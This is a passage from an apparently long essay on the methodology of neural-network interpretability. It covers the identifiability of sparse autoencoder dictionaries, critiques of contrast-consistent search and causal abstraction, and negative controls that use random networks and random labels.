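$$-c_{\text{red}} + c_{\text{blue}} = -(c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}}) + (c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})$$

So they must have identical effects on everything the network does afterwards. The dictionaries' effects differ only when she changes one latent alone. Amplifying "red square" strengthens both redness and squareness in the activations, while amplifying "red" leaves the shape unchanged. Solinsky and Pakhomov could compare the resulting outputs and would have a reason to prefer a dictionary whose latents had more selective effects.

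Conclusions about a latent still depend on which outputs researchers measure. In Pythia-70M, researchers found more latents that are active on plural nouns than latents that affect the verb. A latent that doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are" might still influence whether the model later writes "it" or "they", and a test that measures only verbs would miss this.

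## Mathematical results on when a definition picks out one answer

Someone who knows only that two numbers add to 10 can't tell what they are, because 6 and 4 fit, and so do 7 and 3. If she also knows that the first is 2 more than the second, only 6 and 4 remain. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer. The two dictionaries for coloured shapes reconstruct the same activations perfectly, so perfect reconstruction doesn't identify a dictionary.

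Identifiability matters to circular validation because it affects how often false claims pass. If a thousand incompatible candidates can all get a perfect score, at least 999 of them are wrong, and a perfect score is almost no evidence for any particular one. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a definition has this defect before anyone runs an experiment.

### What counts as the same answer

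Researchers rarely need an answer to be unique in every detail. Two SAEs that list the same directions in a different order don't disagree about anything. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) therefore defines identifiability up to an equivalence relation, written $\sim$:

$$\text{if } P_U = P_V, \text{ then } U \sim V$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are candidate models, and $P_U$ and $P_V$ are the distributions of data they predict for a given way of collecting it. If two candidates predict the same data, they may differ only in ways the researcher has decided to ignore.

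The usual choice, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets out, is to ignore order and scale:

$$Z_j = \psi_j\left(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

The $Z^*$ are the true variables and the $Z$ are the learned ones. The function $\pi$ reorders the variables, and each $\psi_j$ is a reversible change of scale, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sometimes only a weaker result is available, in which a group of learned variables matches a group of true ones but mixes its members. For example, a network might store latitude and longitude on axes turned by 30 degrees. The two numbers together would give a city's position, but neither would be its latitude or longitude.

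Data alone are rarely enough even for this. Suppose two independent properties each follow a bell curve with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same however one rotates the axes, so infinitely many pairs of variables fit. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabeled data without assuming additional structure.

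SAEs assume sparsity. Other methods rely on observing the effects of changes, and what they can identify depends on which changes are available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently when someone brings a magnet near.

### Knowledge as consistency under negation

Training a probe on statements that a person has labelled true or false fits it to that person's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find a model's latent knowledge without labels. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that follows this rule.

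CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The researcher runs the model on both and rescales each group's activations separately, which removes the obvious difference that one group ends in "Yes". She then trains a probe $p$, whose output is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. For each question the loss is

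$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that nothing in this loss is specific to knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Now let the probe output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss becomes

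$$\left[h - \left(1 - (1 - h)\right)\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

The second term vanishes because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is zero. A sum of squares can't be negative, so a probe that counts letters is optimal. With 100 questions there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible patterns of answers, and all of them reach the minimum.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The first term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. Replacing each output $p$ with $1 - p$ gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the probe's answer, and the first term is $(0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$ again. Anyone can do this for whichever questions they like, and so give any probe any pattern of answers at the same loss. (The second term needs a small correction first, because the original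 formula favours low outputs for no good reason.)

Both theorems are about probes in general, whereas CCS trains linear probes, which may be unable to produce some of these patterns. But with 1,000 activations per text, even a linear probe can fit almost any pattern of answers to a few hundred questions, unless the activations are arranged in some special way.

CCS trains the probe on consistency and confidence alone, so the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to find knowledge rather than something else that is consistent. This is true even if consistency was meant only as a necessary condition, which is how Herrmann and Levinstein treat it, since coherence is one of their four criteria for belief.

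Farquhar and colleagues also tested CCS on film reviews given to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", and compared CCS with two simpler methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means clustering. With these words added, none of the three methods classified the reviews as positive or negative better than chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Probes trained with labels could still detect the sentiment, so the activations still contained it.

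In a less artificial version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this description might be wrong, because the probes could be detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

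CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does not use consistency, so the consistency term probably contributed little to CCS's original success.

Burns has suggested that only a few features of a model would be consistent in this way, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model predicts internet text better if it tracks what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could be consistent.

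### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions test what a network does with its activations, so they might seem to avoid the problem. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed causal abstraction, a general framework for such tests, and described patching, steering and SAEs in its terms. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would.

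*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to indirect object identification. The algorithm it tested has one inner variable, which records whether the third name in a sentence repeats the first or the second. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the third name repeats the second, so the algorithm answers "Juana". Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence where the third name repeats the first changes the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". Making the corresponding replacement in the network's activations should change the network's answer in the same way.

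To say which part corresponds, she needs an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. She assigns a set $S$ of these coordinates to the variable, copies them from the other sentence (the source) into the original one (the base), and converts back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(\left[\phi(h_{\text{source}})\right]_S,\ \left[\phi(h_{\text{base}})\right]_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

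Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The researcher trains $\phi$ to maximize IIA, then measures IIA on held-out examples.

Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

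- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
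- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for a newly initialised transformer (the standard design for language models) if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some settings.

The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. A layer's activations determine the input exactly, so the map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable and store the result in one coordinate. After a swap, it can look up activations that make the later layers give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map then runs the algorithm, while the network only passes the input forward and produces the output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

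The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but their experiments also included networks that don't. They used Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. An untrained network can't identify indirect objects by any algorithm, so a false claim passed the test.

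On a second task, small networks had to label two pairs of items as alike if both pairs matched or neither did. Earlier work with linear maps had found the proposed algorithms more easily in the first layer than in later ones. With nonlinear maps, that pattern disappeared, and scores were almost perfect at every layer. On an untrained network, the most complex map scored above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. One of the three candidate algorithms stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the match, because the activations seem to contain the information it needs.

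### What could justify a restriction

Sutter and colleagues' results support returning to linear maps. On the indirect object task, linear maps approached 100% only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. A test with linear maps can therefore fail, as it did on the untrained network.

The choice of linear maps is harder to justify. If a researcher chooses them because they give sensible results, she is using her expectations about the answer to choose the test. If she chooses them because she believes the linear representation hypothesis, her results can't count as independent evidence for that hypothesis. The hypothesis also has known exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite research that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix, so a linear test might miss an algorithm that a network uses.

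A better reason to favour linear maps is that a layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can read a property that lies along a direction in a single step. This supports only a presumption, because later layers could also decode a nonlinear arrangement over several steps.

Another option is to allow complex maps but require them to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on another set, IIA was low. A lookup table would fail the same way, so this requirement excludes lookup tables without assuming linearity. But to support a positive claim, a map would have to pass on a trained network and fail on an untrained one.

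Researchers could also penalise complicated maps. People who work on probes have tried several such penalties, including one based on the number of bits needed to describe the probe, but they never agreed on a principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. Someone choosing between a simple map with 95% IIA and one a thousand times larger with 100% would face the same problem.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They lean towards the linear hypothesis but admit that they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution. A researcher who can't justify linearity can still state it as an assumption and report that the network implements the algorithm if it stores the relevant variables linearly. That claim is weaker, but an untrained network would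 usually fail the test for it.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Sutter and colleagues had to allow very flexible maps to make the test trivial. The networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* have many explanations even under ordinary criteria. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

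They first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then asked which logic gate each neuron in a circuit might implement, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

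A neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 for (1,1). The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Some of this ambiguity arguably comes from the search, which allowed only on and off, since the neuron could be said to compute neither and just count how many inputs are on. That objection doesn't explain why one network should match two different algorithms under intervention.

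When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they checked only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

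Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. A more promising idea is to require reasons for what an explanation leaves out. The circuit search tests only whether a circuit can perform the task alone, so two circuits can both pass. If a researcher disables one of them in the full network and the output doesn't change, the network didn't need that circuit.

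Méloux and colleagues consider whether a unique explanation is a reasonable aim, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison doesn't quite fit circuits, because two circuits that use different neurons predict different effects from damaging the network, even if they predict the same normal behaviour.

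### A composite that saves one activation

Sparsity, the assumption meant to make an SAE's answer unique, can favour the wrong answer. An example with three inputs shows this. Suppose a network represents two properties, one along each axis of a plane. A text with only the first property gives the activations (1,0), a text with only the second gives (0,1), and a text with both gives (1,1). The obvious dictionary has two directions, one along each axis. An alternative adds a third direction along the diagonal, $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$.

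| Input | Active latents with two directions | Active latents with the diagonal added |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, but the second needs fewer active latents. The usual penalty also prefers it, at $2 + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.41$ to 4, just as it preferred the dictionary of coloured shapes. An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the activations it needs:

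$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad f_3 = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

On (1,1), only $f_3$ is active. The first latent now means "the first property without the second", much like Grindrod's latent for women's names other than "Lily". If the researcher tests how well this SAE reconstructs its inputs sparsely, it will get the best possible score, because she trained it to do that.

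The advantage depends on how often the properties occur together. If a fraction $q$ of the texts that have either property have both, the first dictionary uses $1 + q$ active latents per text on average and the second uses 1. When $q$ is 0.3, the composite latent saves 0.3 active latents per text. When $q$ is 0.001, a dictionary of limited size would probably do better to use that latent for something else. So a dictionary should be most likely to include composites for combinations that occur often.

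The best dictionary also depends on the size the researcher chooses. If activations can't be negative, the sparsest dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly consists of the two axes when there are two latents, and adds the diagonal when there are three. The answer is unique at each size, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The three inputs alone can't rule out that the data contain three properties, one for each input.

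### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians proved theorems about sparse codes long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The best known uses the spark of a dictionary $D$, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that someone could build one of them from the others. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, if

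$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m$$

then no vector has two different codes that each use at most $m$ directions. The proof is short. If a vector had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a dependence among at most $2m$ directions, and the dictionary has none that small. The three directions in the plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active latent are unique. Codes with two aren't covered, and (1,1) does have two codes, one with both axes and one with the diagonal alone.

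This theorem takes the dictionary as given, but an SAE has to learn it. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a result for SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations. If such an SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with exactly $k$ active latents, its latents are unique up to order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, as the drop in GPT-4's performance shows, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

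With imperfect reconstruction, researchers need stronger conditions on the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions low mutual coherence, which means that no two directions are very similar. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute dot product between two directions of length one, a standard bound guarantees unique codes, even in the exact case, only for

$$m < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

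The invented SAE from the discussion of Dennett had 2,000 activations, 16,384 latents and 50 active latents per vector. Packing that many directions into 2,000 dimensions forces some of them together, and $\mu$ can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{16384 - 2000}{2000 \times 16383}} \approx 0.021$$

So the bound covers at most 24 active latents, even for the best possible dictionary. A single pair of latents with a dot product of 0.5 would reduce that limit to one. Large SAEs probably contain many such pairs, since they tend to split one latent into several similar ones.

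A dictionary can fail the bound and still have unique codes. A dictionary of random directions would almost certainly have a spark of 2,001, which would make codes with up to 1,000 active latents unique if the reconstruction were exact. But nobody knows a fast way to compute the spark of a large dictionary, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the conditions. The paper also says the usual encoder may be too simple to find the solutions that the theory covers.

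Some newer theorems apply directly to SAEs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that SAEs recover the true features if very few are active at once and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. The second condition is hard to reconcile with superposition. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $2n$ directions can satisfy it, for example each axis and its opposite. A 2,000-dimensional space therefore allows at most 4,000 features, and researchers train large dictionaries because they expect a model to have many more. Related concepts such as "cat" and "dog" also seem likely to have somewhat similar directions, which would give them a positive dot product.

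Researchers have more control over assumptions about the data. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. A theorem guarantees that the autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. The method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs, but a researcher can write pairs in which only the sentiment changes.

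### How often the wrong answer wins

A proof that many answers reach the minimum doesn't give the probability that training will find a wrong one. If CCS chose at random among $10^{30}$ patterns of answers, it would essentially never find the correct one. Yet the probes classified sentiment accurately on ordinary film-review prompts. Training is more likely to reach some solutions than others, depending on the starting weights, the optimiser and the prompt, and the correct answer may often be one of the likelier ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that their theorems don't show which probe CCS will learn.

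In one of their experiments, the failure rate varied with the method and the model, even though the researchers had designed the prompt to cause failure. The prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company, and ended with a new text she had not yet answered. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies, though they remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were much less affected. Results on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, were accurate with or without Alice's politics in the prompt.

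Small changes to a natural prompt also affected the probes' accuracy. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt told a fictional professor to interpret each question literally, but the CCS loss provides no reason to choose that prompt.

Méloux and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one minimal match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. But those networks have only a handful of neurons and learn a few logic gates. To see whether the problem disappears with size, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They think that anyone who expects large language models to be free of the problem should explain why. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is in language models. The three-input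 example doesn't either. It shows that composite latents can win, but not how many of the 34 million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are composites. To estimate that, researchers would need networks whose features they already knew.

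## Controls with a known answer: random networks and planted structure

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a negative control. If a researcher analyses it in the usual way and gets the same score as on a trained network, the score isn't measuring what the trained network learned. For a positive control, she builds some structure into a network or its training data and checks that her method finds it. If the method misses that structure, its failure to find deception in a chatbot is only weak evidence that there is none.

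For the bathroom scale, the 20 kg weight was a positive control, and a negative control would be to check that it reads zero with nobody on it. For a claim about features, the two controls estimate the two pass rates that decide how much a pass is worth. A method that finds planted features 90% of the time looks good until it also "finds" them in 80% of random networks, because a pass then multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.8 \approx 1.1$. (Maul's blank questionnaires were a negative control for the standard checks in psychology.)

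### Random labels for a probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so one that predicts nouns and verbs accurately may have learned the task from its labels instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control to distinguish these cases. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives the activations for one word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as "adjective". The control has four steps.

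1. Give every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Use that tag wherever the word occurs, so that "table" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design to predict the random tags from the same activations.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

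Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random tag, so the network can't have learned the tags. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
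| Linear, reduced capacity | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| With a hidden layer, reduced capacity | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on random tags. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, was the usual precaution against oversized probes, but it did little to make the tagging probes with hidden layers more selective. An earlier paper had compared probes to thermometers placed around a network, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

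Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Judged by accuracy alone, the first layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which is easier there.

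The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is fair if "encodes" means only that the information is present. Hewitt and Liang also put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input. A linear probe on the untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. So a selective probe can succeed on an untrained layer by using information that the layer passed on from the embeddings.

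*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another objection, which concerns the random tags. It tested a method that gets the answer from the language model through a prompt, and the method scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a random task. I think it is right to, because activations usually reveal which word they belong to, and the word determines its random tag. A high control score may therefore mean that words are easy to identify from the activations, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

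Researchers can design a control around whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's chain of thought (its written step-by-step reasoning) will work when someone patches it into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

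### Random weights in the network

Random labels test the probe, but an SAE has no labels to randomise. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
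- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Then they ran the usual labelling pipeline on 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged the marked tokens in the fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the noise version stayed close to chance.

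The noise version shows that the score can distinguish activations that have a consistent relationship with words from activations that don't. But a network can score well whether or not training produced that relationship. For the 70-million-parameter model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. The gap narrowed in larger models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

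Heap and colleagues did find a measure that told trained and random networks apart. For each latent they calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to 16 different tokens has 4 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it stayed low, so their latents were mostly detectors for one word or a few. The Golden Gate latent, which responds to the bridge in several languages, would presumably have a higher entropy than these.

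The noise version also had high entropy, but its labels were no better than guesses, so high entropy isn't enough. A latent with both high entropy and a high label score has a label that predicts its activity and doesn't just name a token. A researcher who saw only the label scores would miss this difference between a trained network and a random one.

### What a random network inherits

It seems strange at first that a random network should contain anything to label. But its input is text, and text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. Suppose that a word's embedding is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero, so $x = Dz$. A random layer multiplies $x$ by some matrix $W$:

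$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The result is a sum of a few entries from a new dictionary, $WD$, weighted by the same strengths, $z$. An SAE trained on the random layer's output could recover $z$ exactly.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which can add structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or pure noise through a random two-layer network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They leave open how much of the effect in language models comes from the text and how much from the architecture.

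A defender of SAEs can therefore say that the random-network results aren't false positives, because a latent for "the" tracks "the" in both random and trained networks. I think this is correct, but researchers who count the "features" in a language model usually mean to describe what it learned, and word detectors that exist before training weren't learned. StefanHex's worry about mistaking structure in a dataset for structure in the model applies fully here, because a random model has no learned structure.

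The reply also implies that random networks should do badly when the relevant concepts aren't already easy to read from the input. Heap and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure far better from trained networks than from random ones. A rare word such as "serendipitous" appears as a unit in the text, but chess notation doesn't mark when a knight is attacking two pieces at once, so a network has to compute that.

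### Random directions in the dictionary

In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the language model is an ordinary trained one and the random part is inside the SAE. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions keep their random starting values while the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, whose random weights decide what each latent responds to, so that only the activation threshold and the decoder learn
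- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting values stays at 0.8 or more.

Most of the tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The abstract says that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, and for the soft-frozen decoder this is nearly true. With 160 latents active at a time, one standard SAE design explained 85% of the variance in the activations when fully trained and 79% when soft-frozen. In another design, label accuracy was 0.90 for the trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. An editing test changes one fact about an entity, for example putting Paris in Japan, and checks that others, such as the language Parisians speak, stay the same. The trained version scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73.

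The results for fully frozen parts are less dramatic. A frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and a frozen encoder 60%, and both had editing scores of around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had a label accuracy above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5).

A soft-frozen direction isn't very random, either. If $r$ is its starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$, then the rule allows

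$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u, \qquad d \cdot u = 0.6$$

So training can give a latent a similarity of 0.6 to an initially unrelated direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. The soft-frozen SAE is better evidence that directions can score well without being exactly right than that random directions do as well as learned ones.

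The label scores for the frozen and soft-frozen decoders are also less surprising than they look. A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was trained in both versions. Only freezing the encoder makes the activation pattern random, and the labels for that version were much worse.

One result counts heavily against sparse probing, a common test in which a researcher picks the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new ones. With 225 active latents, fully trained SAEs and SAEs with frozen decoders both scored 0.70, and SAEs with frozen encoders scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will align with almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest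 that new SAEs should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found signals in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had separately tested each of the thousands of small volumes into which a scan divides the brain. If someone tests 50,000 volumes in which nothing is happening and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.001, about 50 will pass by chance. Brain researchers already knew how to correct for the number of tests, but many didn't.

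*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there. The paper begins with its equivalent of the salmon, a randomly initialised copy of BERT (Google's 2018 language model) given 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at $p < 0.05$, and a simple probe did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but it wouldn't remove effects that are large compared with guessing and no larger than in a random network.

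The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the average height of a population calculated from a sample. To do this, a researcher states three things: the questions $\mu$ that the explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation she will consider, and the measure of error $D$. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\left(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\right)\right]$$

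For a circuit, $q$ might be the question of what the network outputs when someone sets one component to zero. The researcher reports the smallest error, how much the chosen explanation varies between samples, and whether other explanations do equally well. If they do, she should report the whole set instead of picking one. The paper leans towards judging explanations by their usefulness, but it notes that a realist needs the same information, since she can't claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several.

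She should also compare her result with a null model, a network without the mechanism she claims to have found. The procedure for a probe is simple. She trains it on the real network and records its accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights. If $k$ of them do at least as well as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match the real score, $p$ is $8/101 \approx 0.08$. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so 20 are enough to test at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

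The paper tests this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT at each layer. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The random networks for this task kept the trained word embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced that to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly, and by the last layers the difference between the two was very clear.

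The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Words such as "awful" reveal a film review's sentiment even if each word has a random vector, so the trained layers had little to add. The paper says much the same about parts of speech, and describes the quantity of interest as the trained network's improvement over the random one.

The paper's claim that no dead salmon can remain if the null model has fully random weights is too strong. The paper's own formula guarantees only that a test at the 0.05 level lets through up to 5% of false results, so someone who tests a thousand latents without correcting for the number of tests can still expect up to 50 salmon. A low $p$ also shows only that training made a difference to the score. The trained network could have learned something that merely accompanies the property named in the label, as with the "deception" latent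 that was more active on sarcasm.

### New cases as a check

The linguist Christopher Potts has replied differently to the random-network results, arguing that structure found in random networks fails to generalise to new cases. If he is right, researchers can easily distinguish it from structure that a network has learned by testing an explanation on inputs unlike those they used to find it.

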